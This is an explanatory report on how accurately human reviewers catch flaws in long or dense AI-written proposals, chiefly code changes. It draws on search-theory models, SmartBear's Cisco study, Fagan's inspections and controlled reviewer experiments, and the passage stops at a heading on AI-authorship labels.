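# How well people catch flaws in AI-written proposals as the proposals grow longer and denser

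## What reviewer accuracy means and why length might lower it

In human review, a person reads a piece of work and decides whether it may go ahead. Programmers review each other's code before adding it to a program, referees review papers for journals, and lawyers review contracts before a client signs. AI systems now produce much of this material, faster than anyone can read it. So it matters what share of the errors a reviewer catches, and whether that share falls as the work gets longer.

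Suppose a programmer has an hour to review an 800-line code change written by an AI system, and the change contains eight errors. That length is large but realistic. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of generative AI and review quality, counts anything above 500 changed lines as large. The programmer reads for the full hour and leaves three comments. Two identify real errors, which the AI system then fixes, and the third objects to code that was fine. She then approves the change.

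The 800 lines she reviewed are a proposal, meaning any work submitted to a person for approval, such as a code change, paper, grant application, contract draft, report or plan. Programmers call theirs a pull request, a set of code changes that an author submits for review before it joins the main program. A flaw is an error that a competent reviewer should object to. The detection rate is the share of the flaws present that the reviewer reports. She reported two of the eight flaws, so her detection rate was 25%. Her third comment was a false alarm, meaning it reported a flaw where there was none. The other six flaws are escaped flaws, which remain after approval. Because an AI system wrote them, accepting them also counts as overreliance, the usual term for accepting an AI output that is wrong. If she had approved the change without writing any comments, that would have been a silent approval.

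Review speed is the amount read per hour, here 800 lines. Findings per line is the number of flaws reported divided by the number of lines reviewed. A manager with access to the log would put it at three in 800, since the log doesn't record which comments were right. The log also doesn't record the six flaws the reviewer missed. Findings per line is therefore easy to compute but hard to interpret, because it falls both when reviewers miss more flaws and when authors make fewer errors.

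The detection rate also has a weakness, because a reviewer who objects to every line will score 100%. See (2015), in *Sample records for visual inspection process*, describes an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in which 82 inspectors examined 140 precision parts for nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, but also 35% of the good ones. At those rates, inspectors given 100 parts, ten of them defective, would reject eight or nine defective parts and more than thirty good ones.

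### Length, density, volume and time

A reviewer who says she can no longer keep up may mean that proposals have got longer, that they have got denser, that she has more of them to review, or that she has less time for each page. People often treat these as one problem, partly because they tend to occur together.

Length is the number of lines or pages. Density is the number of separate claims, decisions or cross-references a reviewer must check per line or page. *Propositional density*, a paper on ageing and cognitive impairment, calculates a linguistic version of density by dividing the number of basic statements in a sentence by the number of words. "The old gray mare has a very large nose" makes five statements in nine words, a density of 0.56. A sixteen-word sentence about a farmer makes six, a density of 0.375, so it has more to check in total but less per word.

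Density can also change while length stays the same. *Task Demands and Sentence Reading Comprehension among Healthy Older Adults* discusses two eight-word sentences that a person has to match against a picture, "It is the dog that bites the horse" and "The dog that bites the horse is big". Any picture of a dog biting a horse matches the first sentence, but to match the second, the reader must also confirm that the dog is big. Code is presumably similar. Reviewing a hundred lines that rename one variable is easier than reviewing ten lines that change who may read a customer's records.

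Volume is the number of proposals per reviewer. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026 the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Over the same period the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If review at that company got worse, either change could be the reason. (Half of the pull requests were still no longer than 61 lines, so an 800-line change sits far out in the tail.)

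Time per page is what remains of a working day after the other three are accounted for. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses this as an inequality in which the number of submissions, multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs, must not exceed the reviewer time available. If it does, some submissions go unread or all of them are read less thoroughly. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, though the arithmetic is hard to dispute. Counting submissions is not enough, because some need more time than others. Naito compares a patent application that has three claims and ten pages of specification with one that has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. The larger application is twelve times as long and somewhat denser, with one claim per 2.4 pages compared with one per 3.3.

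Naito cites research on patent examiners as evidence that time matters. Promoted examiners get fewer hours for each application, and they search less, grant more patents, and grant patents of lower average validity. The applications are presumably no longer than before, so this finding would be about time rather than length.

The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Splitting an 800-line change into four shortens each proposal, but the reviewer still has 800 lines to read, and her time per line stays the same unless she gets more hours.

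### More flaws, more misses

Reviewers can miss more flaws in a longer proposal without becoming less accurate, because it can contain more flaws. Suppose a reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each flaw, independently of the other flaws and of the proposal's length. Her chance of catching all *n* flaws is 0.7ⁿ, so her chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. That is 30% for one flaw, 83% for five and 97% for ten.

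The reviewer's accuracy is constant in this calculation, and more flaws escape only because there are more to miss. So if a team doubles the size of its changes, constant accuracy predicts twice as many escaped flaws per change. Only a larger increase would be evidence that length harms review. If accuracy were constant, smaller changes would not help, because the same 800 lines split into four pieces would contain the same flaws and 30% of them would still escape.

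### One hour, more lines

Accuracy per flaw is unlikely to hold at 70%, though, if reviewers still have only an hour. Search theory can help estimate how fast it might fall. Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986) recounts that the field began in the Second World War, when the mathematician B. O. Koopman and his colleagues in the US Navy's antisubmarine research group developed its basic concepts. One result was the random-search formula, which gives the chance of finding an object from the ratio of the area a searcher can sweep in the time available to the total area. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives the formula by cutting the searcher's path into many short pieces, assuming each is placed at random in the area, and multiplying the chances that each one misses the object.

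For a reviewer the formula becomes

p = 1 − e^(−kt/L)

where *p* is the detection rate, *k* the number of lines she can scrutinise in a minute closely enough to see a flaw in them, *t* the minutes she has, and *L* the length of the proposal in lines. Let *k* be 4 and *t* be 60, and let there be one flaw per 100 lines. In any one minute, the chance that a particular flaw lies within the four lines under scrutiny is 4 divided by *L*, which for 800 lines is 0.5%. The chance that it has escaped all sixty minutes is 0.995 to the sixtieth power, or about 74%. That leaves a detection rate of 26%.

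| Lines in the change | Flaws present | Detection rate | Flaws found | Flaws escaping | Flaws escaping if detection stayed at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 70% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 4 | 45% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 800 | 8 | 26% | 2.1 | 5.9 | 2.4 |

The programmer who found two flaws out of eight did about as well as the formula predicts. As the change grows from 200 to 800 lines, the number of flaws found rises by less than one, while the number that escape rises about tenfold. Of the 5.9 that escape at 800 lines, 2.4 would have escaped at constant accuracy because there were more flaws to miss. The other 3.5 escape because the reviewer has less time per line. She may even feel more productive reviewing the long change, since she reports slightly more flaws in the hour. But with these numbers she will never find more than 2.4 flaws an hour on average, however much code she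 is given.

The formula uses length only to calculate the time available per line. If the reviewer has four hours for the 800 lines, her detection rate returns to 70%. In this formula, the lower rate for longer proposals is therefore an effect of having less time per line. Length itself would have an effect only if the detection rate still fell when review time grew in proportion to length.

This is only an illustration, and nobody measured the four lines a minute or the one flaw per 100 lines. The formula assumes that the reviewer looks at lines at random, that every flaw is equally hard to find and that she never tires. The first assumption is plainly wrong for someone who reads from top to bottom, but it makes little difference at 800 lines. The U.S. Coast Guard compares random search with a perfect sweep, in which the searcher never covers the same ground twice and never overlooks anything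 within range. *Predicting Search Performance for Multiple Targets* (1980) also compares random and systematic search, for people looking for things by eye. A reviewer with a perfect sweep would catch every flaw in 200 lines, 60% of the flaws in 400 and 30% of those in 800. At 800 lines, a perfect sweep raises her catch rate only from 26% to 30%, because she has time to read less than a third of the lines either way.

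Other departures could matter more. A reviewer who knows where errors tend to be can look there first and do better than random, just as Richardson's optimal plans concentrate effort where the object is most likely to be. Fatigue would lower accuracy, and so would cross-part flaws, which are visible only when someone compares two or more separate parts of the proposal. In blocks of fifty lines, the 200-line change has six pairs of blocks to compare and the 800-line change has 120, so a reviewer with four times the hours would still have less time for each pair.

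Reviewers do not always have a fixed time limit. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies Koopman's formula to a worker who checks an AI draft and chooses when to stop, weighing the time spent checking against the time needed to clean up an error that ships. If an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to clean up once it has shipped, the best stopping point lets an error through in about 0.85% of drafts, provided that the AI system errs more often than that. Lijo does not vary the length of the draft. But if a draft four times as long takes four times as long to search, the same calculation gives 3.4%, so even a careful reviewer with no deadline would rationally let more errors through in longer work. As Lijo points out, the exact figures hold only for this detection curve.

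### What each kind of study can establish

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing how many flaws a proposal contains, which researchers can arrange by planting the flaws themselves. They can also isolate the effect of length by giving different reviewers long and short versions with the same flaws and the same time per page, though few experiments do so. Planting flaws makes the review less realistic. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to spot than accidental ones, and participants usually know they are in a study and face no consequences for missing a flaw. For studies of AI assistance, Lijo recommends instead that an independent auditor check the finished work without knowing which pieces had AI help. Such an audit can count accidental flaws, except those the auditor also misses.

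Records of past reviews cover many real proposals and show how comments, review speed and approvals vary with size, but they don't contain a detection rate, because nobody counted the flaws present. The common advice to keep a code review to between 200 and 400 lines comes from such records. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines declined in open-source AI projects and suggests reviewers may be paying less attention. That is plausible, but cleaner code would produce the same decline. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that machine comments inflate the apparent effort of review unless researchers separate them out. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots accounted for about half of all comments. Approvals without comments are also ambiguous, since the reviewer may have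 read every line and found nothing, or read none. Problems that appear after approval could provide a check. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, and took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that such measures miss defects and incidents.

Surveys and interviews add evidence of what reviewers believe they do, and why. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by the time they spend on each, and running the code ranked about one place higher for AI-written changes than for human ones. Because the ranking doesn't measure time, it cannot show whether they spent longer on the review as a whole. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 27% of developers said they ran into subtly incorrect code about half the time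 or more. That figure covers only the flaws they noticed. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the problem at hand but broke the way people normally view their mail, which the team realised only after the code had gone in. Respondents can report an escaped flaw like this one only if it eventually surfaces.

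## Records of past code reviews: findings as changes get larger

The advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time comes from a 2006 study by SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. The study covered programmers at Cisco who used the product. Recommended limits on reviews existed before then, but the early ones applied to speed and time rather than length.

### Fagan's inspections at IBM

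In the 1970s IBM turned code review into a formal procedure called an inspection. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan (1976) recommended a team of four: a trained moderator, the program's designer, the programmer who coded it and a tester. Each of them first studied the code alone. They then met, and one person, usually the coder, talked the others through the code, covering every branch, while they looked for errors.

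Fagan gave working speeds for systems programs of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. He advised meetings of at most two hours, because most teams caught fewer errors after that until they had done something else. Two hours at 150 lines an hour is 300 lines, in the middle of today's range of 200 to 400. SmartBear's book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, credits Fagan with a procedure for reviewing up to 250 lines. But the speed depended heavily on the kind of program. A team at the insurer Aetna inspected the code of a business program at 539 lines an hour, so a two-hour meeting there could have covered more than 1,000 lines.

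Fagan also reported "error detection efficiency", the percentage of all errors known by some later date that inspections had found. At Aetna, design and code inspections together found 38 errors per 1,000 lines. Testing found another eight per 1,000 lines, and the first six months of use found none, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. In a systems-programming project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Both figures are probably too high, since the totals leave out errors that nobody noticed.

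Fagan also used findings per line, but to judge the code. He ranked six modules by the number of errors inspectors found per 1,000 lines, which ranged from 15 to 31, and suggested redesigning the worst one or testing it harder. As he noted, the ranking holds only if inspectors catch a fairly constant share of the errors. SmartBear later used the same ratio to judge the reviewers, which instead requires assuming that all the code is about equally bad.

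### The Cisco study

In the ten months to May 2006, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's teleconferencing software, before it was added to the main program. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, according to SmartBear's summary on the developer site CM Crossroads. The average of 1,280 lines per review was more than three times the limit SmartBear later recommended, though a few very large changes may have raised it. The reviewers worked in SmartBear's own tool, which recorded the lines and the hours. There were no meetings, printouts or stopwatches, SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

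SmartBear concluded that reviewers should take on fewer than 200 to 400 lines at once, read fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. At that pace they could expect to find about 15 defects an hour.

Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* goes through the book chapter that describes the study's methods, which the summary leaves out. SmartBear did not fully trust the defect counts in its tool's database, so it drew 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and analysed the discussions in each. It counted any code change that would not have happened without the review as a defect, so the counts include matters of taste as well as flaws. It found no defects in 61% of the 300 reviews. The average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines, and reviews of fewer than 200 lines often had several times that rate.

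(The CM Crossroads summary also mentions a sample of 300, but describes it as reviews in which the author had annotated the code for the reviewer. It can't be the same sample. According to the book, annotated reviews never had more than 30 defects per 1,000 lines, and some of Conley's 300 had as many as 130.)

SmartBear had an obvious interest in the results. Its main commercial claim was that reviews in a tool like its own find as many bugs as formal inspections in a fifth of the time. But Conley points out that the study included no formal inspections for comparison. The advice on length looks less like a sales pitch, but the reasoning behind it is weak.

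The summary wrongly derives a one-hour limit on reviews from its limits of 400 lines at once and 400 lines an hour. Because 400 lines an hour is a maximum speed, 400 lines should take at least an hour, and someone who reads 200 lines an hour would need two. The time limit needs other evidence, such as the sharp fall in effectiveness after about an hour that Conley says the book reports.

### Findings per line and findings per hour

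SmartBear bases its length limit on a chart in which the number of defects found per 1,000 lines falls steeply for changes above 200 lines. Defects found is a fair measure for comparing two reviewers who read the same code, which is the example SmartBear uses to justify it, but the chart compares reviews of different code. Dividing by lines corrects for this only if small and large changes contain equally many flaws per line, and nobody at Cisco knew how many flaws there were. A 2,000-line change might consist mostly of code that a programmer moved from one file to another, with few flaws to find.

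Elsewhere in the study, SmartBear took few findings per line as a good sign. In about 15% of reviews, the author had annotated the change beforehand, and reviewers found almost nothing wrong with these changes. SmartBear thought that authors might have caught their own mistakes while annotating, or that the notes might have made the reviewers less careful. After reading a sample of the annotated reviews, it chose the first explanation, because reviewers were still arguing with the notes and asking about other parts of the code. Conley finds the second more believable and wanted to know how often reviewers caught defects in the annotated lines. Neither SmartBear's summary nor Conley mentions a similar check on whether few findings per line in the long changes meant the code was clean.

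The number of defects found per hour suggests a simpler explanation. According to Conley, 94% of the reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour whatever their size, and the book calls the hourly rate constant. Findings per line equal findings per hour divided by lines per hour. At a steady 15 defects an hour, a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour will report 75 defects per 1,000 lines, one who reads 450 will report 33, and one who reads 900 will report 17. The sample average was 32, so at that steady rate anyone reading much faster than 450 lines an hour would fall below it by arithmetic alone. SmartBear's evidence about speed is very similar to this result. It reports that above 450 lines an hour, findings per line were below average in 87% of cases.

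The same arithmetic would explain the result on length if reviewers spent about as long on large changes as on small ones. They would then have fewer findings per line on large changes but a steady number per hour, much as in the fixed-time model, and the remedy would be to give them more time for large changes.

However, SmartBear also found no clear relation between the size of a change and how fast people read it. If neither reading speed nor findings per hour varied with size, findings per line shouldn't vary with it either. The hourly rate probably varied more than the book suggests, since the 94% of reviews with fewer than 20 defects an hour include the 61% that found nothing.

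Very small changes also distort a chart that plots defects found per 1,000 lines against the size of the change. One defect in a 20-line change counts as 50 per 1,000 lines, so a change that short will show either zero or at least 50. The chart would have high points at the left even if reviewers were equally accurate at every length.

The Cisco records therefore support only the claim that reviewers given more lines of code did not report proportionally more defects. Nobody measured a drop in the detection rate at 200 or 400 lines.

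The advice also changed meaning as it spread. Atlassian, which makes software for programmers, attributes the finding to Cisco and tells readers that most bugs "are found in the first 200 lines". SmartBear's chart doesn't show where in a change bugs were found, because it compares whole changes of different lengths.

### The "70 to 90%" figure

Smart Bear's white paper *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* also says that reviewing 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes will find 70 to 90% of the defects. The company's current web page, *Best Practices for Code Review*, repeats the figure, and neither gives a source. The white paper next presents the chart of defects per 1,000 lines to support the length limit. That chart cannot yield a percentage, because the white paper's glossary defines the measure as the number of defects found, "not how many there are".

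The figure may come from older work on formal inspections, since Fagan's 82% lies near the middle of the range, though his other figure, about two thirds, is below it. If the figure does come from that work, it belongs to a different procedure. At Aetna, three to five people inspected the design as well as the code, and they covered the code at 539 lines an hour, which is faster than SmartBear says anyone should go.

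Programmers who review their own work seem to catch less. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) reports that, in training course records, design reviews caught 53% of the errors introduced during design.

### Reading speed and differences between reviewers

Those courses teach the Personal Software Process, in which programmers review their own work and log their time and errors on each program. The logs also include errors found later, so researchers can estimate what share a review removed. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used data sets of 371 and 246 programs to study the effect of review speed. Speed still mattered after they adjusted for other factors that might distort the comparison. This is better evidence than the Cisco chart because the outcome is closer to a true detection rate. However,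 the study concerns time per line rather than length, and its programmers were checking their own code rather than someone else's.

Bell Labs had taken a similar approach two decades earlier. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) combined data from several hundred inspections with later test results, and related the effort spent per 1,000 lines to how effective the inspection was. The lab could then recommend reading speeds based on what inspectors had missed as well as what they had found.

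Adjusting for the reviewer is important because reviewers differ so much. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, ran an experiment at Lucent Technologies while developers there were writing a compiler of more than 55,000 lines. Over 18 months and 88 inspections, they randomly assigned the code to teams of one, two or four reviewers, and to one or two rounds of inspection. Neither team size nor the number of rounds made a significant difference to the defects found. They stopped the inspections with one reviewer and one round early in the experiment because those were finding the fewest defects. They could not measure detection rates directly, so they used findings per line, which they called "always available" but inaccurate.

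In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) examined why the same 88 inspections varied so widely. Longer pieces of code produced more findings, as one would expect if they contained more flaws. But the correlation was only 0.40, so size alone accounted for about 16% of the variation. In a model that also included the code's function and who had reviewed it, the presence of two particular reviewers explained slightly more of the variation than size did. If a company's best reviewers tend to get its small changes, records like Cisco's will make small changes look easier to review than they are.

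Preparation time was also a poor guide to how many defects a reviewer found, with a correlation of only 0.26. Porter and colleagues left it out of their model because careful reading turns up more defects, but finding more defects also makes a review take longer. Some of the slow reviews at Cisco may likewise have been slow because there was a lot to find.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that at Microsoft, the share of review comments that a change's author considers useful falls as the review includes more files, though the decline is noticeable only from 20 files upwards. A change to more files is more likely to include code that the reviewer has never seen, which may partly explain the decline. On average, authors considered 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% when the reviewer was seeing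 it for the third time.

The share of useful comments also leaves out every flaw that nobody commented on. So does the finding that only about 15% of comments point to a possible defect, which is part of the basis for the paper's title, *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. A reply on the blog Entropic Thoughts, *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, objects that the 15% isn't a detection rate, since reviewers also write many comments about other things. If reviews averaged four comments each, 15% would still mean 0.6 possible defects per review.

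### Comments, position and size in open-source projects

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Each pull request had at least one reviewer and changed at least two files. GitHub and similar sites list changed files in alphabetical order, and the study examined whether reviewers miss flaws more often in files further down the list.

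Files in larger pull requests were much less likely to receive comments. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment (the chance of a comment divided by the chance of none) by about 8.7%. This compounds, so ten more files cut the odds by about 60%. If each file in a five-file pull request had a 20% chance of receiving a comment, the chance would be about 9% with 15 files and 4% with 25. The expected number of files with comments would therefore stay near one, at 1.0, 1.4 and 1.0 respectively.

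Reviewers with a fixed amount of time might produce this pattern, but it could also come from the kind of work that large pull requests contain. For example, renaming a function can change 25 files and give a reviewer no reason to comment on 24 of them.

To estimate how often reviewers missed bugs, Rahman and colleagues checked whether the next pull request to change each file fixed a bug in it. If so, they counted the earlier review as having missed a bug. This was the case for 56.7% of files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. These percentages cover only files that somebody changed again, so they do not mean that reviewers missed bugs in more than half of all files.

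The effect of position is very small. Files with a later bug fix had an average position of 8.95 and the others 8.58, a difference of 0.044 standard deviations. Some of this difference may come from pull request size, because only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so comparing first and thirtieth place partly compares pull requests of different sizes. Some may also come from file names, because files early in the alphabet may do different work from files late in it. However, in an earlier survey by the same researchers, only 42.4% of reviewers said they followed the alphabetical order, which would make any real effect look smaller. A controlled experiment on file position, covered in the next section, found a much larger effect.

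Pull requests that changed two or three files had the highest rate of later bug fixes, above 60%. The rate dropped to 35.1% for those with ten files and rose again to more than 59% for those with over 20. Rahman and colleagues suggest that reviewers have too little context for a very small change and too much to take in for a very large one, but they do not recommend aiming for ten files.

There are other possible explanations. Many small pull requests are presumably repairs to troublesome files, which soon need repairing again. The dip at ten could come from a few projects that routinely change the same ten files together, such as for a new release. Over the whole range, the correlation between size and later bug fixes was 0.017, so files in larger pull requests had almost no tendency to need more fixes in these records.

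This finding is hard to reconcile with the results on comments. If ten more files cut the odds of a comment by 60%, and comments prevent bugs, then larger changes should have a clearly higher rate of later bug fixes. Either most comments do little to prevent bugs, which is possible because many concern style or maintenance, or later bug fixes are a poor measure of what reviewers missed.

### Why later bug fixes are a weak measure of escaped flaws

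Rahman and colleagues classified a commit, a recorded set of changes, as a bug fix if its description contained "bug", "fix", "fixup", "error", "crash" or "fail". Two experienced developers checked 384 commits by hand and agreed with the labels at least 96% of the time. The method is therefore good at recognising bug fixes, but connecting a fix to the review that should have caught the bug is much harder.

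In their own example, a file appears in pull requests 5, 10, 33, 41 and 57, and number 33 fixes a bug in it. The method counts that bug as one the reviewers of number 10 missed. But the bug might have entered in number 5 or long before, or the fix might respond to a requirement that didn't exist when number 10 went through. Conversely, if number 10 introduced a bug that nobody fixed until number 41, and number 33 only added a feature, the method would wrongly count number 10 as clean.

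Leaving out the files that nobody changed again also inflates the percentages. Suppose reviewers approve 100 files and 60 of them never change again. Of the other 40, 23 receive a bug fix next. The method divides 23 by 40 and gives a rate of 57.5%, close to the 57.49% in the actual data, although only 23% of the approved files needed a fix. If the share of files changed again differs between large and small pull requests, this alone could make one size look safer than another.

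Programmers keep returning to complicated files at the centre of a project, and these files attract both discussion and bug fixes. This may explain why files with a later fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after adjusting for the size of the pull request. Rahman and colleagues call this pattern an "attention-effectiveness gap" and conclude, correctly, that comments don't guarantee that a review caught the bugs. But the records can't show whether the files would have needed even more fixes without the comments. The researchers did not adjust for how complex each file was or how often it changed, and they describe their results as associations rather than causes.

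Even if researchers could trace every bug fix to the right review, they would find only the flaws that reviewers missed. Flaws that reviewers caught are removed from the code before approval, and the number of comments doesn't show how many there were, because most comments are about something other than flaws.

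## Experiments with code reviewers: position, memory and labels

Few experiments that test code reviewers with planted flaws have studied length. Most keep the code the same and vary something else, such as the order of the files or whether they are labeled as AI-written. One experiment compared short changes with long ones, but those changes also differed in other ways.

### First and last files

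Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether a flaw is harder to find when its file comes last. They wrote a code change of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and planted one flaw in each of two files. They randomly assigned 56 participants to see the first flaw's file at the top and the second's at the bottom, and 50 to see the reverse. They asked everyone to review as they normally would, set no deadline and did not mention the flaws.

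One was a "corner case" flaw, a mistake at the edge of a rule. According to a note above a function, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the code gives it only to levels above 2 and below 5, so customers at level 2 miss out on it. A reviewer has to compare the note with the code to notice the mistake.

The other was a missing "break". The code multiplies the shipping cost by a different number for each country in a list. In Java, an entry in this kind of list normally ends with "break", which stops the program from running on into the next entry. The UK entry lacks one, so the program multiplies the cost by 1.27 and then by 2, the multiplier for countries not on the list, and British customers pay twice the correct shipping cost.

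| Flaw | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The paper's main result is that the odds of finding the corner-case flaw were 64% lower when it came last than when it came first. Reviewers found the flaw 34 times and missed it 22 times when it came first (odds of 1.55), and found it 18 times and missed it 32 times when it came last (odds of 0.56). The detection rate fell by less, from 61% to 36%, a relative drop of about 41%.

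Later papers have misreported this result. According to Rahman and colleagues, participants were 64% more likely to catch a bug in the first file than in the last. This treats odds as probabilities and applies a result about one flaw to bugs in general. The figure happens to be nearly right for the corner-case flaw, which reviewers were 69% more likely to find in the first file than in the last. But it is too high for the two flaws together, because reviewers found the flaw in the first file 60 times out of 106 and the one in the last file 42 times, which made them 43% more likely to find a flaw in the first.

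Reviewers found the missing break nine percentage points more often in first place than in last. The difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that position had no effect. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between 10 points in favour of last place and 28 in favour of first.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position matters less for flaws that reviewers recognise as a familiar pattern. One participant who found the missing break said they always looked for missing breaks because they had overlooked them before. Another, who missed the corner case, admitted not reading the note carefully. The idea is plausible, since someone losing concentration might still spot a familiar mistake but stop checking code against its documentation. However, two flaws are too few to test the idea, and the gap between the two effects is small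 enough to be chance.

Viewing time may explain part of the position effect. The first file was on participants' screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. After the researchers showed them both flaws, 73% of participants said that position had not influenced whether they found the corner case.

The same paper counted comments in 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source Java projects. About 12% of the pull requests (26,685) had a review comment from a human. In pull requests of up to ten files, later files received fewer comments, even after adjustment for lines changed and for whether the file contained tests.

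Every participant reviewed the same amount of code, so the experiment tested the effect of position rather than length. Fregnan and colleagues expected a stronger effect in longer changes, but stopped at five files because they feared that more people would give up. The overall detection rate was still only 48%, and 30 of the 106 participants found neither flaw, even though the researchers had already excluded anyone who spent less than ten minutes and left no comments. The change had fewer than 280 lines, well within SmartBear's limit of 200 to 400, for which the company promises a detection rate of 70 to 90%. However, SmartBear assumes a review of 60 to 90 minutes, and these were probably shorter.

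### Flaws that span two parts of a change

Both of those flaws sat within a single file. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) also studied flaws that span different parts of the code, which they call "delocalized defects". They used real changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor, and planted most of the flaws themselves.

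One of these changes lets users rearrange the columns in a file browser. It includes a function that expects a column's old position followed by its new one. Elsewhere, the code that calls this function gives the new position first. Each part looks correct alone, so a reviewer has to compare them to see that the order is wrong. The same change also has two local flaws, both off-by-one errors in checks on column numbers, which a reviewer can spot without looking at other code.

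To find a cross-part flaw, a reviewer has to remember one part while reading another. Baum and colleagues therefore expected people with more working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task, to find more of these flaws. Fifty people, 46 of them professional developers, each reviewed one small code change and two larger ones. Afterwards, 45 of them took a memory test that involved remembering letters while doing sums.

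Memory scores had a correlation of 0.24 with the number of cross-part flaws found and −0.01 with the number of local flaws found. So memory seems to help a little, but only with cross-part flaws. Time spent was a better predictor of cross-part flaws found, with a correlation of 0.44.

This is a reason to think that density matters separately from length. Suppose two changes are each 200 lines long. One adds twenty unrelated functions, and the other changes the inputs a function requires and updates thirty places that use it. A reviewer can forget each function in the first change before reading the next, but has to remember the new requirements throughout the second.

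If memory is the problem, putting related parts next to each other should help. Baum and colleagues tested this by showing reviewers the larger code changes in orders that their theory rated as good or bad. The median reviewer found 10.1 flaws an hour in the order rated good and 7.0 in the one rated bad. The averages were much closer, at 9.9 and 9.1, and the difference could easily be due to chance. They wanted at least 60 participants but got 50, so the result is inconclusive.

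### Short and long changes

The same experiment is the closest that any of these studies came to testing length, because the three changes varied so much in size.

| | Small change | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Separate parts | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| Possible pairs of parts | 3 | 105 | 210 |
| Average review time | 8.5 minutes | 23.9 minutes | 26.9 minutes |
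| Time per line | 16 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 6.9 seconds |
| Flaws present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Detection rate, all flaws | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Detection rate, cross-part flaws | 76% | 35% | 21% |

Some flaws are harder to find than others, so Baum and colleagues compared a single type, a function call with two values in the wrong order. The small change contained one such flaw, which 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found. Change A contained two; 19 reviewers found one and 16 found the other, an average of 35%. *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, which reports an experiment on splitting changes, cites this result as evidence that people review small changes better.

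Reviewers had a detection rate of 76% on the small change and 35% on change A, but length may not be the reason for the difference. They could take as long as they liked, and they chose to spend 5.6 times as long per line on the small change. According to the random-search formula, that alone could account for the drop. A detection rate of 76% corresponds to an exponent of 1.43, and dividing the exponent by 5.6 gives 0.25, which corresponds to a detection rate of 22%. The actual rate on change A was higher than that, so the result doesn't require any separate effect of length.

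The incentives may have encouraged participants to hurry, because Baum and colleagues offered three €200 prizes, drawn at random among those who found more flaws per hour than the median. Change A also included a lot of code that the programmer had only moved, which people may reasonably read faster.

Tiredness is another possible explanation, since everyone reviewed the small change first, but it was probably not the main one. People spent about a third less time on whichever larger change came second, yet they found the misordered values in change A about as often when it came second (36%) as when it came before change B (34%). This also counts slightly against the explanation based on time, although with 25 people in each group, a moderate drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

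It is also unclear whether the larger changes overloaded reviewers' memory. If they had, people with low memory scores should have lost the most accuracy, but Baum and colleagues could not detect such a pattern. They leave open the possibility that reviewers put in less effort.

Comparing the two larger changes is more informative about density. Change B was less than half as long as change A, and reviewers spent more than twice as long on each line. Yet they caught the same share of its flaws overall and a smaller share of its cross-part flaws. Change B had more complicated logic and twice as many pairs of parts to compare, which may have cancelled out the advantage of being shorter. But the two changes also contained different flaws, and those in change B may have been harder to catch.

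In a larger experiment, reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Singh and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied complexity and asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision to a piece of code. Greater complexity made the developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions. Each developer judged a revision rather than searching a long change, so the finding concerns complexity, which is close to density, and not length.

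Baum and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no detailed data from controlled settings on how the complexity of a change affects its review. Their own experiment partly filled that gap, but it did not separate size from complexity or time. No experiment with code reviewers seems to have varied length while keeping the flaws and the time per line the same.

### Labels saying that AI wrote the code

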